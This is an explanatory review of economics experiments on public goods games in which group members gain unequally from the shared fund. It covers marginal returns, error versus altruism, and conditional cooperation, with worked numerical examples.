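# Laboratory evidence on public goods games in which players value the good differently

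## How the game works when players value the good differently

A public goods game is an experiment in which each member of a small group receives an endowment of money or tokens and decides how much to keep and how much to contribute to a shared fund. The fund pays every member, including those who contributed nothing. Economists use the game to model goods such as clean air or national defence, which are hard to withhold from people who did not help pay for them. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each member earns most by contributing nothing. Benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing is called free-riding.

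In the simplest version of the game, all players gain equally from the fund, but people seldom gain equally from real public goods. Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020) note in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements* that all taxpayers share the costs of dams and parks although some live much nearer to them than others, and that countries have unequal stakes in climate change. Experimenters reproduce such differences by paying some members more than others for each token in the fund. They can then observe how the members who gain most behave when their partners gain less.

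### The payoff

In the standard linear game each player starts a round with *e* tokens. Player *i* puts *gᵢ* of them into a group account and leaves the rest in a private account, where each token is worth one unit of money. Everyone decides at the same time. If *G* is the total in the group account, the player's earnings for the round are:

*earningsᵢ = e − gᵢ + mᵢ × G*

The number *mᵢ* is the player's marginal return, known in the literature as the marginal per capita return (MPCR). *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) defines it as the ratio of benefit to cost when a player moves one token from the private account to the group account. If a private token is worth one unit, the marginal return is the amount a token in the group account pays that player.

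A player who moves one token from the private account to the group account loses 1 from the first and gains *mᵢ* from the second, a net change of *mᵢ* − 1. This change does not depend on what the other players give. If a player's return is below 1, giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns the player the most whatever the others do.

Every member earns a return on each token a player gives, so the group gives up 1 and receives the sum of the members' returns. If that sum is more than 1, each token given raises the group's total earnings, which are highest when everyone gives their whole endowment. The dilemma exists whenever each member's return is below 1 but the sum of the returns is above 1.

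Most experiments repeat the game, often for ten rounds, and players know when it will end. Standard theory still predicts that players who care only about money will give nothing in any round. Giving in the last round cannot influence later play, so they have no reason to do it. Players who foresee this have nothing to gain from giving in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The prediction is the same for a return of 0.30 as for one of 0.75, so the theory gives no reason why a player who values the good more, but still at less than 1, should give more than anyone else.

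### An example with four players

In a group of four, each player has 20 tokens, and a token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it. Each token given to the public good earns 0.5 for each of the two high-valuation players and 0.3 for each of the two low-valuation players, or 1.6 in total. Giving a token therefore raises the group's earnings by 0.6, but a high-valuation giver loses 0.5 and a low-valuation giver loses 0.7.

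| Who gives all 20 tokens | Total in group account | Each high-valuation player earns | Each low-valuation player earns | Whole group earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Only the high-valuation players | 40 | 20 | 32 | 104 |
| Only the low-valuation players | 40 | 40 | 12 | 104 |
| Everybody | 80 | 40 | 24 | 128 |

When only the two high-valuation players give, they earn 20 each, the same as if nobody had given. Their two returns of 0.5 add up to 1, so as a pair they get back what they put in. The gain of 24 goes entirely to the other two, who earn 32 each. Each giver depends on the other to break even. If one of them stops giving, that player earns 30 and the remaining giver earns 10.

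A low-valuation player who gives the full endowment earns more than if nobody had given only when all three others also give everything, and then by just 4 tokens. If only the two high-valuation players do so, the group account holds 60 tokens and pays the low-valuation player 18, less than the 20 that player would have earned if nobody had given. A high-valuation player who gives everything needs only two others to do the same to come out ahead.

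When everyone gives all 20 tokens, the high-valuation players earn 40 each and the low-valuation players earn 24. If the low-valuation players instead gave about 8.6 each, everyone would earn about 28.6, but the group's total earnings would fall from 128 to about 114. The rules of the game do not determine whether equal contributions or equal earnings are fairer. Players do not have to choose between the two when every member of the group has the same return, because equal contributions then produce equal earnings.

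### Four ways in which players can differ

Researchers use "heterogeneous" to describe groups whose players differ in what the public good pays them, what their private account pays them, how productive their contributions are, or how large their endowments are. Only the first two differences change how much a player values the good relative to keeping the money.

In the simplest case, players get different returns from the good. Otten and colleagues put players in groups of three and gave each player 20 units per round. Each unit contributed returned 0.75 units to one player and 0.50 to each of the other two. A unit kept was worth the same to all three.

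Varying what the private account pays also produces this kind of difference. Fisher, Isaac and colleagues (1995), in *Heterogenous demand for public goods*, used groups of four in which each token in the group account paid every member 0.6 cents. A token in the private account was worth 2.0 cents to two members and 0.8 cents to the other two. Dividing 0.6 by these values gives returns of 0.30 and 0.75, respectively. All four members earned the same amount from the group account, but the high-valuation players gave up less for each token they contributed.

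Under the definition of the marginal return, changing the value of either account changes a player's valuation of the good. Which account the experimenter adjusts should not matter to a player who looks only at the ratio of benefit to cost, but it may matter to one who cares about fairness. In the four-player example above, everyone earns the same if nobody gives, and the high-valuation players earn increasingly more than the others as contributions rise. In the design that Fisher and colleagues used, the low-valuation players earn more if nobody gives, because they get 2.0 cents for each token they keep and the high-valuation players get 0.8. If everyone gives everything, each player earns 2.4 cents per token of endowment and the gap closes. A dislike of unequal earnings would therefore push low-valuation players towards giving in Fisher and colleagues' design and away from it in the four-player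 example, even though both designs have players with high and low returns.

Productivity is how much one player's contribution adds to the good for everyone, and it is distinct from valuation. The two are easy to confuse because either can reduce what a player loses by contributing. In a group of four players who all have a return of 0.4, doubling one player's productivity makes each token she gives count as two, so she and each of her three partners get back 0.8 per token. Doubling her valuation instead also gives her 0.8 from her own token, but her partners get only 0.4 each. She loses 0.2 per token in both cases, while the total benefit to the others is 2.4 in the first and 1.2 in the second. Higher valuation also makes her gain more from what the others give, which higher productivity does not.

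Kölle (2015), in *Heterogeneity and cooperation*, varied players' valuations of the good and their productivity separately. Compared with uniform groups, unequal valuations harmed cooperation and made it harder for players to enforce it by punishing one another, whereas unequal productivity raised and stabilised contributions. Kölle attributes the difference mainly to externalities, the effects of a player's contribution on others.

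If a player with 40 tokens and a player with 20 get equal returns from the good, they lose the same amount on each token they give. The richer player has more to contribute but does not value the good more, so evidence about rich and poor players should not be taken as evidence about players who value the good differently. Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023) survey earlier experiments in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*. They report that unequal endowments tend to reduce cooperation, with the rich often giving more than the poor in absolute terms but less as a share of what they have. They find that unequal productivity has a neutral or positive effect, and that unequal shares of the good have an apparently neutral one, with players often contributing in proportion to their share. The finding on unequal shares is in tension with Kölle's result, and it shows at least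 that not all experiments find harm from unequal valuation.

Wang and colleagues' own experiment also differs from the linear game in that players receive the good only if total contributions reach a set amount. In such a threshold game, giving can be the selfish choice for a player whose tokens would bring the total up to that amount, so a contribution is weaker evidence of generosity or fairness than the same contribution in a linear game.

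These experiments also differ in what players are told. Reuben and Riedl, who studied groups of three, told all their subjects every group member's return. Fisher and colleagues told theirs only that private values were not necessarily the same for everyone. A player who does not know that a partner gains more from the good has little reason to resent that partner for giving too little, so the second design is better suited to detecting how a player's own return affects contributions than to detecting disagreements about fair shares.

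### What uniform groups do

Testing whether mixing players with different returns changes their behaviour requires a baseline from groups whose members all have the same return. The usual one comes from *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988), which studied groups of four and of ten, with a return of either 0.30 or 0.75 for every member. At both returns, the group earned the most if everyone gave everything, but each player earned the most by giving nothing, so a selfish player had no reason to behave differently at one return than at the other.

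Groups with the higher return contributed more in the final period. Fisher and colleagues, who used these data as their benchmark, report that groups with a return of 0.30 contributed an average of 3.65 percent of the optimal number of tokens, while groups with a return of 0.75 contributed 26.35 percent. With an endowment of 20 tokens, that would be less than one token per player compared with a little over five. The final period gives a sharper comparison because players cannot be giving to encourage others in later rounds.

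Free riding was also more common among players with a lower return. Fisher and colleagues call a player a strong free rider if he or she contributes less than a third of the tokens. In their uniform four-person baseline groups, an average of 91.6 percent of players with a return of 0.30 were strong free riders across all rounds, compared with 25 percent of players with a return of 0.75.

Players typically begin by giving a substantial part of their endowment and give little by the final rounds. The fall is much steeper when the return is low. In sessions at the University of Arizona from 1984, again with uniform groups of four and ten, average contributions at a return of 0.30 fell from 43 percent of the endowment in the first round to 17 percent in the tenth. At a return of 0.75, they started at 60 percent and finished at 57 percent, with no clear trend in between.

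The decline may occur because players need a few rounds to learn that keeping their tokens pays better, or because they understand this from the start but cut back when they see others giving less than they are. A falling average is consistent with both explanations and doesn't show which players cut back first.

The baseline does not hold for every group size either. Isaac and Walker found no sign that adding members alone increased free-riding, although larger groups did worse when their size also lowered the marginal return. Isaac and colleagues later found that groups of 40 and 100 provided the good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. In groups that large, raising the return from 0.30 to 0.75 made no visible difference. One possible reason is that, at a return of 0.30, a contributed token produces a total benefit of 1.2 tokens in a group of 4 but 30 tokens in a group of 100, so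 anyone who cares even slightly about the others has far more reason to give. A mixed group of four is therefore best compared with uniform groups of four.

### Asking players in advance

Ordinary rounds show what players gave, but not what they would have given had the others behaved differently. A player who contributes 5 tokens may be willing to give 5 regardless, or may expect the others to give 5 and want to match them. The strategy method, which the game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1967, addresses this by having players state what they would do in response to each possible choice by the others, before anyone's choice is known. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) adapted it to the public goods game in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*.

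The subjects were 44 students in Zurich, who played in groups of four with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 for everybody. Each student first made an ordinary contribution decision, then filled in a 21-row table with how much he or she would give for each possible average contribution by the other three members, from 0 to 20 tokens.

People have little reason to answer hypothetical questions carefully, so the experimenters tied the answers to money. After everyone had finished, a four-sided die picked one member of each group. That member contributed the amount in their table, while the other three contributed what they had chosen in the ordinary decision. Suppose the three had given 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth member's table had 5 in the row for an average of 6. The fourth member then contributed 5, the total came to 23, and the group account paid each of them 9.2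 tokens. Nobody knew beforehand whose table would count, so any row could affect what its author earned.

Fischbacher and colleagues had their subjects play only once because in a repeated game a player might promise to match others just to get them to contribute more later. A selfish player should write zero in all 21 rows of the contribution schedule. About a third of the students did so, while half entered amounts that rose with the contributions of the others, a pattern called conditional cooperation.

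The standard table has a weakness for mixed groups because players respond only to the average contribution of the other members. An average of ten tokens from the other three might mean that all three gave ten, or that high-valuation players gave nearly everything while a low-valuation player gave little. A player who thinks that those who gain more ought to give more would want to answer differently in the two cases, but the table has only one row for both.

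### Privileged groups

All the high-valuation players described so far have a return below 1, so they too earn more by keeping their tokens. For a player with a return above 1, giving everything is the dominant strategy. Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) calls a group privileged if at least one member has an incentive to see the good provided, even if that member has to pay for all of it.

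Reuben and Riedl (2007), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, give the fight against international terrorism as an example. The United States and the United Kingdom, as likely targets, can be expected to contribute because the benefits to them exceed the costs. Some continental European countries may think they are unlikely to be attacked and that contributing would cost them more than they would gain. In the laboratory version, each group had three members with 20 tokens each. One member had a return of 1.5 and the other two had a return of 0.5.

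If only the high-valuation member gives, all three earn 30 tokens. If all three give everything, the high-valuation member earns 90 and the other two still earn 30 each. The two low-valuation players, giving together, just recover what they put in, and all of the extra gain goes to the partner, who would have given anyway. They might reasonably doubt that the partner's large contribution was a kindness that called for any return. So a privileged group is sure of some of the good if its members follow their interests, but its total earnings can fall far short of the maximum. Here the group earns 90 tokens when one member gives alone and 150 when all three give everything.

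Neither the four-player example nor most experiments with unequal returns include such a member. High-valuation players can still gain by giving together, even if the others give nothing. If the two in the example had returns of 0.6 instead of 0.5, each would earn 24 tokens when both gave everything, compared with 20 when nobody gave. But either could earn 32 by keeping their tokens while the other gave everything, so the higher return makes cooperation more rewarding without removing the temptation to leave the giving to the other.

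There are several possible explanations for how players in that position behave. They may respond only to their own return, in which case a player with a return of 0.75 would give about as much in a mixed group as in a uniform one. They may instead match what others give, so that low contributions from low-valuation partners would reduce theirs. Unequal returns may also divide the group over what is fair, with some members expecting equal contributions and others equal earnings, and high-valuation players may give according to whichever view they hold.

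## The case that a player's own return decides how much it gives

The simplest account of a group whose members value the good differently is that each player gives more when giving a token costs less, and largely ignores what the good is worth to anyone else. On this account, the remaining variation is error, which arises when some players misread the payoffs, experiment or stop concentrating. Players need to know only their own return, which is often all anyone knows outside the laboratory.

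If a player's own return decides how much they give, players of both types should give as much in a mixed group as in a group of only their own type. A group with two members of each type should therefore give about the average of what the two kinds of uniform group give.

### Ten mixed groups

Fisher and colleagues tested this with ten groups of four people who had played the game before in other groups. The private account paid the two types differently, so giving a token cost a high-valuation player 0.2 cents and a low-valuation player 1.4 cents. A token from either type earned the other three members the same total, 1.8 cents.

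After ten periods the experimenters privately gave each player a new value for the private account, so that players with the high return switched to the low one and vice versa. Because the same 40 people played with both returns, a gap between the types could not be due to more generous people happening to draw the high return.

High-valuation players gave more on average in all 20 periods. The 90 percent confidence intervals for the two types were separate in only one of the first ten periods, but in all of the second ten. Players may have responded more strongly in the second half because they had by then experienced both returns. Someone whose private tokens had just dropped in value from 2.0 cents to 0.8 would almost certainly have noticed that giving had become cheaper.

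Total contributions also roughly matched the own-return account's prediction. The mixed groups' average lay between those of Isaac and Walker's two uniform baselines in 18 of the 20 periods, and it did not differ significantly from the average of the two baselines combined in any period. But the total could also fall in the middle if high-valuation players gave less than they would in uniform groups, low-valuation players gave more, and the two changes cancelled out.

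### Seeding and poisoning the well

Fisher and colleagues named two ways in which partners' valuations might affect contributions. High-valuation members might "seed" the group by leading the others to contribute more, or low-valuation members might "poison the well" by lowering everyone's contributions.

The idea of a poisoned well came from an earlier experiment by Fisher and Schatzberg (1988), which Fisher and colleagues describe. The experiment used prisoner's dilemmas, two-player games in which each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. Pairs with high rewards for cooperating cooperated more than pairs with low rewards. When the rewards differed within a pair, the low-reward player behaved just like a low-reward player in an equal pair. The high-reward player cooperated more than their partner, but less than high-reward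 players in equal pairs. A player's own incentives alone can explain how the low-reward players behaved, but not why high-reward players cooperated less in unequal pairs.

The public goods experiment showed the same pattern, but more weakly. High-valuation players gave less on average in mixed groups than in uniform groups in 16 of the 20 periods, but the difference was not statistically significant in any single period. Low-valuation players gave more in mixed groups than in uniform groups in 15 of the 20 periods. That difference was significant in three periods, in all of which contributions in the uniform groups hardly varied.

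Among high-valuation players, the share of strong free riders, who gave less than a third of their tokens, was 25 percent in uniform groups and 37.5 percent in mixed ones. Among low-valuation players, it was 91.6 percent in uniform groups and 87.5 percent in mixed ones. Neither difference was significant. Each of the 40 players in the mixed groups had the high return once, so 37.5 percent is 15 people, compared with ten at the uniform groups' rate. The five extra free riders could easily be due to chance, but they could equally reflect a real effect that ten groups are too few to establish.

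Fisher and colleagues found a significant shortfall among high-valuation players more often when they pooled the periods than when they tested each one separately. But pooling treats ten decisions by the same people as independent evidence, and group members also see one another's contributions, so the pooled tests overstate the strength of the result.

In the first five groups, high-valuation players gave noticeably less than their baseline during the first ten periods, much as in the prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters wondered whether these players had forgotten that private values could differ, so they reminded the last five groups before each half, and the shortfall largely disappeared. Fisher and colleagues called it a mystery, and ended up more sceptical of general claims about seeding and poisoning than when they started.

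### How error can pass for generosity

Any contribution from a selfish player with a return below 1 is a mistake. Suppose such a player has 20 tokens and slips in one round out of five, giving a random number from 0 to 20. The slips average 10 tokens, so the player gives an average of 2 tokens per round. A selfish player with a return above 1 means to give all 20 but, with the same rate of slips, averages 18. Errors can only raise the first player's contribution and lower the second's, which can look like kindness in the first and free riding in the second.

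In *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (1996), Palfrey and Prisbrey argue that the usual design of public goods experiments has misled experimenters. Most of these experiments give every player a return below 1, so the only observable mistakes are contributions that are too high. An average contribution of 20 or 30 percent may therefore reflect a good deal of confusion and little altruism.

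A constant rate of error does not explain why people give more at a return of 0.75 than at 0.30. Error can explain the difference only if people make more mistakes when mistakes cost them less, which is plausible. Giving a token costs a player 25 percent of its private value at a return of 0.75 and 70 percent at 0.30, so the player has more reason to be careful at the lower return. Under this assumption, even players who care nothing for their partners will give more when their own return is higher, a pattern that standard theory does not explain.

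### Tracing each player's response to cost

Separating error from generosity requires observing the same person at many different returns, including some above 1. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, did this with groups of four at the California Institute of Technology. Each round, the computer drew a new private value for each player's tokens, with every whole number from 1 to 20 francs equally likely. The group account paid each member a fixed, publicly announced amount per token. If that amount was 6 francs, a player whose tokens were worth 20 francs had a return of 0.30 that round, and one whose tokens were worth 8 had a return of 0.75. A player whose tokens were worth 4 had a return of 1.5 and gained by giving. Players knew how the values were drawn but saw only their own.

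Over ten rounds, such a player's decisions reveal a rule, which is to give a token if it is worth less to the player than a certain multiple of what the group account pays the player for it. The multiple is 1 for a purely selfish player, higher for a more altruistic one, and lower for one who would pay to keep money from others. Decisions that break a player's own rule count as errors.

The single rule that best fitted everyone's decisions had a multiple of 1.1, which means giving at any return above about 0.91. It misclassified 12.5 percent of decisions. Players who stood to gain by giving failed to give only 4 percent of the time, so background error was small. A different statistical method, which allows for random variation in how much players enjoy giving, put the multiple at 1.64 for players in their first sequence of rounds with a given payoff and 1.40 in their second, equivalent to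 returns of about 0.61 and 0.71. The size of the estimated generosity depends on the method, but under both methods a player's own cost of giving is the main influence on whether they give.

The results of Palfrey and Prisbrey's later experiment, with 48 economics students in Barcelona, were even closer to pure self-interest. The single multiple that best fit all the players was exactly 1. Individual players' multiples were spread almost evenly on either side of 1, with about as many spiteful players as altruistic ones.

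The Barcelona data may also explain why contributions usually fall over time. Average giving was about 3.58 of 9 tokens in both the first five rounds and the last five, but players made fewer errors as the game went on. Those with returns above 1 learned to give more and those with returns below 1 learned to give less, so the two trends offset each other. When Palfrey and Prisbrey excluded the rounds in which players earned more by giving, leaving only the kind of round that most experiments use, they found the usual decline. On this reading, players in ordinary uniform groups give less over time mainly because they are learning, rather than because their partners disappoint them.

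Error rates differ widely between experiments, which makes the explanation harder to determine. Palfrey and Prisbrey's 1993 paper cites an experiment by Saijo and Yamaguchi in which players with a return of about 1.4 gave only 58 percent of their tokens, although giving everything would have earned them the most. In Palfrey and Prisbrey's own experiment, players who gained by giving gave 96 percent of their tokens. Palfrey and Prisbrey had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

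Brandts and Schram (2001), in *Cooperation and Noise in Public Goods Experiments*, asked each player in every period for a schedule of contributions, one for each of several rates of exchange between the private and the public good. A schedule reveals more than a single choice because a confused player's entries should not form a sensible pattern. Brandts and Schram concluded that error alone could not explain the schedules, and they found essentially two types of player. One cared only about their own earnings, as the strict own-return view requires. The other also cared about other people in some way, and some features of the data suggested that these players were reacting to one another.

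### The return to oneself and the return to others

Raising the return for everybody in a uniform group makes each contributed token cost its giver less and benefit the other members more. A player who gives more at a return of 0.75 than at 0.30 may be responding to either effect. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, separated the two by having a contributed token pay one amount to the giver and another to each of the other members.

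Their 32 undergraduates each had 25 tokens, worth 5 cents apiece if kept, and made ten decisions on paper with no news of what anyone else had done. A die then picked the one decision that counted. The giver got back either 2 or 4 cents per token, so giving cost either 3 cents or 1. The amount paid to each other member ranged from 2 to 12 cents, and groups had two or four members. Three pairs of decisions differed only in what the giver got back:

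| Group size | Each other member receives per token | Average given if the giver gets back 2 cents | Average given if the giver gets back 4 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 cents | 4.9 tokens | 10.7 tokens |
| 4 | 6 cents | 10.5 tokens | 14.3 tokens |
| 2 | 6 cents | 7.7 tokens | 11.7 tokens |

In every pair, people gave much more when giving cost them less, and Goeree and colleagues found that this cost influenced contributions most. But the benefit to others also affected giving. In groups of four, when giving a token cost 3 cents, average giving more than doubled as the payment to each other member rose from 2 cents to 6.

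To measure the two influences, Goeree and colleagues fitted a model in which players want money for themselves, put some weight on the money others receive, and make mistakes. The probability of giving *x* tokens is

*P(x) = exp(U(x)/μ) / Σ exp(U(k)/μ)*, summing over every possible contribution *k* from 0 to 25,

where *U(x)* is the player's expected earnings plus *α* times the expected earnings of the others. The number *μ* measures error. When it is very large, players choose almost at random, and when it is close to zero they nearly always pick the best option. The best fit had *α* = 0.10 and *μ* = 19, with payoffs in cents. An *α* of 0.10 means that a typical player would give up 10 cents to give somebody else a dollar.

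With altruism removed (*α* set to zero) and *μ* left at 19, the formula predicts that a player would give an average of about 9.6 tokens when each cost 1 cent and 5.4 when each cost 3 cents. So error alone can produce a large response to a player's own return. But at a cost of 3 cents it would produce the same 5.4 tokens however much the others gained, whereas the actual averages at that cost ranged from 4.9 to 10.5.

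The own-return view is about at its strongest when this estimate is applied to the mixed groups in Fisher and colleagues' experiment. Each token there brought the other three members 1.8 cents. A player who valued other people's money at a tenth of their own would count that as 0.18 cents, which nearly covers the high-valuation player's loss of 0.2 cents but falls far short of the low-valuation player's loss of 1.4 cents. A little altruism and some error would therefore be enough to produce the gap between the types, without anyone reacting to what their partners gave. The estimate comes from different people playing a different version of the game, so the close match for high-valuation players may be luck.

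Economists disagree about what kind of altruism this is. In *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (1997), the published version of their Caltech study, Palfrey and Prisbrey found evidence of "warm glow", a satisfaction in giving that does not depend on how much others benefit. It was small on average and varied between people, and they rejected any effect of concern for others' earnings. If they are right, a partner's valuation of the good should make no difference to how much a player gives. Goeree and colleagues found that concern for others' earnings fitted their data better than warm glow did, and that adding warm glow to a model that already included this concern explained almost nothing more. Their design is the more direct test, since it changes the benefit to others while holding the giver's own cost fixed. Their results count against the claim that others' valuations make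 no difference, but a weight of one-tenth on others' earnings is small enough to be consistent with those valuations hardly mattering.

### One-shot games with many returns or many players

Most of this evidence comes from people who faced several returns in the same session. They may have given more at the higher returns partly because they could compare them with the lower ones. In two large studies, each person faced only one return, and the results conflict.

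For *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions in the one-shot public goods game* (2020), Van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues recruited 648 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to play in groups of three for ten rounds, with new partners each round. Each player had one of twelve returns between 0.367 and 0.833, the same as their partners'. Average contributions rose steeply up to a return of about 0.55, more slowly up to about 0.7, and hardly at all after that, levelling off near 63 percent of the endowment. In the first round, before anyone had seen what others gave, the pattern was the same but weaker, with contributions of 38 percent at the lowest return and 68 percent at the highest.

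If players respond only to their own return, that curve implies members of a mixed group with returns of 0.35 and 0.55 should give very different amounts, while members with returns of 0.70 and 0.83 should give about the same. If the two types in a mixed group give the same amount, it may simply be because both are on the flat part of the curve.

Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2023), in *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments*, found no effect of the return on contributions. Each of their 952 participants made one contribution decision in a group of four, where everyone had the same return, either 0.4 or 0.8. In the main experiments, people gave an average of 42.3 percent of their endowment at the lower return and 41.6 percent at the higher one. Other participants with a return of 0.8 had half the endowment, so full cooperation would earn each person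 the same amount as at 0.4. They gave 47.0 percent, which was not significantly more. The results were similar for British participants online, Innsbruck students online and Innsbruck students in a laboratory. The pooled sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 8 percentage points, far smaller than the 30-point gap in van den Berg and colleagues' first round.

Inattention does not seem to be the reason, since everyone had to answer questions about the payoffs correctly before going on, and people who expected others to give more gave more themselves. But they expected about the same from others at a return of 0.4 as at 0.8. Experience of the game may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Van den Berg and colleagues' participants played two practice rounds first and knew they would make a series of decisions, while Struwe and colleagues' participants made only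 one.

### What the view leaves unexplained

Palfrey and Prisbrey's players gave less than players with the same return in Isaac and Walker's uniform groups, which should not happen if only a player's own return matters. In rounds when their return was 0.30, they gave 5 percent of their tokens, compared with 20 percent in Isaac and Walker's groups. At 0.75, the figures were 37 and 50 percent. To check whether their procedures were responsible, Palfrey and Prisbrey ran a session in which everyone had a publicly announced return of 0.30. Contributions closely matched Isaac and Walker's, so something about the changing, mixed environment had lowered giving.

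The experimenters suspected that players could no longer signal generosity, because a partner who saw a contribution could not tell whether it had cost the giver anything. In two further sessions they revealed everyone's private values, but contributions did not rise, and if anything they fell. Since returns in this design varied from round to round as well as between players, the result does not show that differences between players alone were responsible. It is still hard to reconcile with the view that players look only at their own cost. Fisher and colleagues, whose own data were ambiguous, counted it as evidence for a poisoned well.

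Individual reactions also vary more than the own-return view predicts. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) studied how conditional cooperators responded when returns within the group became unequal. About 17 percent gave more when they received the high return and less when they received the low one, as the view predicts. Another 27 percent reacted to only one of the two returns. A further 25 percent changed their contributions in the same direction whichever return they received, which cannot be a response to the cost of giving.

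The view also doesn't explain why players respond to what their partners have already given. Ashley, Ball and Eckel (2010), in *Motives for Giving*, reanalysed data from Isaac and Walker and from another well-known experiment, following individual players from round to round. Players who had given more than the rest of their group tended to cut back in the next round, and they adjusted more strongly than players who had given less. A player who considered only the cost of giving would have no reason to do either.

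Groups in which everyone has the same return cannot show how much of the effect of a higher return comes from the lower cost of giving and how much from expectations about others. A player with a return of 0.75 loses little by giving and can also expect generous partners, who lose just as little. Struwe and colleagues cite an experiment by Gächter and Fages (2023) in which a higher return led people to expect more from others, and those expectations drove the difference in giving. In a mixed group, a high-valuation player still loses little by giving but has less reason to expect much from partners with lower returns.

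## The case that players match what others give

The second explanation is that people base their giving mainly on what their partners give or are likely to give. A high-valuation player gives a lot when the partners do and little when they don't, although a token costs that player the same in both groups. Fischbacher and colleagues, whose Zurich experiment introduced the contribution table, say this conditional cooperation can be a motive in its own right or a result of other motives, such as reciprocity or a dislike of unequal earnings.

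### How common matching is

Four of the 22 conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment matched the others exactly, but most gave somewhat less than the others' average. Only 11.9 percent of the entries in their 22 tables were higher than that average. Six other students, who were neither conditional cooperators nor free riders, nearly matched the others' average up to 10 tokens, but above that they gave less the more the others gave.

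The types also behaved differently in the ordinary decision. Conditional cooperators gave an average of 8.4 tokens, players with hump-shaped tables gave 9.0, and free riders gave 2.0, although the free riders' tables contained only zeros. Fischbacher and colleagues note that a selfish player might give something in the ordinary decision to get a larger contribution from the fourth member, whose contribution is set by their table. But at a return of 0.4 this would rarely be profitable. An extra token raises the average by a third of a token, so a fourth member who matches the average exactly gives a third of a token more, and the first player gets back about 0.53 tokens. Some of the free riders' ordinary contributions were probably mistakes.

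In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications. Researchers had used different criteria to sort players into types, so Thöni and Volk applied one refined set of definitions to all the data. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did. Katuščák and Miklánek (2025), in *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation*, put the usual share of conditional cooperators in these replications at around 50 percent. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, put the share of players with hump-shaped tables at about 10 percent.

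These shares depend on how researchers define the categories. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) put the share of strong conditional cooperators, who match others' average contribution one for one or nearly so, at 38.8 percent. Only 9 percent of the Zurich students matched exactly, but the broader category also includes people who came close.

### Why giving falls when people match imperfectly

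In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) examined whether matching could explain the usual decline in contributions. Their 140 students filled in the contribution table and also played ten ordinary rounds in groups of four, which the experimenters reshuffled every round. Everyone had a return of 0.4. In each round, players also guessed the average contribution of the other three and earned a small bonus if they were close. Half the sessions started with the table and half with the ordinary rounds, and the order did not detectably affect the tables.

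A player's table and their guess about what the others will give together predict what the player will give. Someone who expects the others to average 7 tokens, and whose table has 4 in the row for 7, should give 4. But people gave an amount between the entry in their table and the amount they expected from the others, so they matched others more closely when playing than their tables predicted. The difference was largest in the first five rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some players were trying to encourage cooperation among the people they might meet later.

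Expectations changed gradually. The rule that best described them was approximately:

*new expectation = 0.12 + 0.57 × old expectation + 0.42 × what the others gave last round*

A player who expected 10 tokens and then saw the others give 6 would expect about 8.3 in the next round.

Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions. When every simulated player gave exactly what they expected from the others, contributions stayed close to the starting average of 8 tokens. When the players combined their tables and expectations as the real students had, contributions fell about as fast as in the laboratory. Expectations therefore fell because contributions fell, not because people grew more pessimistic on their own. Even on the least favourable reading of the estimates, the way people revised their expectations could reduce contributions by only 14 percent over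 the last nine rounds.

The simulated decline did not require free riders. Fischbacher and Gächter gave every player the same average table, in which a player contributes 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for each token the others contribute on average. Contributions fell almost as they had before, though they levelled off towards the end. Each player follows the same rule from round 1 to round 10, and gives less because the others have given less, not because anyone's motives change.

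Palfrey and Prisbrey attributed the decline in contributions mainly to learning. Fischbacher and Gächter argue against learning as the only cause, citing Andreoni's (1988) finding that contributions recovered when the game restarted. Players who had learned that keeping tokens earned them more would presumably not have forgotten it. Learning could still account for part of the decline. Players' decisions about how much to give may also partly shape their expectations, because a player who has already decided to give little may prefer to believe that the others will do the same.

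### Matching in a mixed group

Fischbacher and Gächter's players all had the same return, but imperfect matching has a further consequence when returns differ. In a hypothetical group of four, two high-valuation players give 14 tokens each in the first round and two low-valuation players give 6 each. After that, each high-valuation player gives 90 percent of the other three's average from the previous round, and each low-valuation player gives 50 percent.

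In the first round, each high-valuation player's partners give 14, 6 and 6 tokens, an average of 8.67, so that player gives 7.8 in the second round. Each low-valuation player's partners give 14, 14 and 6, an average of 11.33, so that player gives 5.7. The last two columns apply the same rules to groups in which all four players are the same type.

| Round | High-valuation player, mixed group | Low-valuation player, mixed group | High-valuation player, uniform group | Low-valuation player, uniform group |
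|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 |

By the fourth round, a high-valuation player gives 3.8 tokens in the mixed group, compared with 10.2 in a group of only high-valuation players. Someone who saw only the mixed group could easily conclude that this player cared little about the good. Low-valuation players give more in the mixed group than they would among themselves, but not enough to make up the difference. The mixed group averages 3.2 tokens per player in the fourth round, while the average across the two uniform groups is 5.5. If only a player's own return mattered, the two averages would be the same.

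Contributions decline only because players do not fully match what others give. If all four players matched exactly, the group's total would stay at 40 tokens and each player would soon give about 10.

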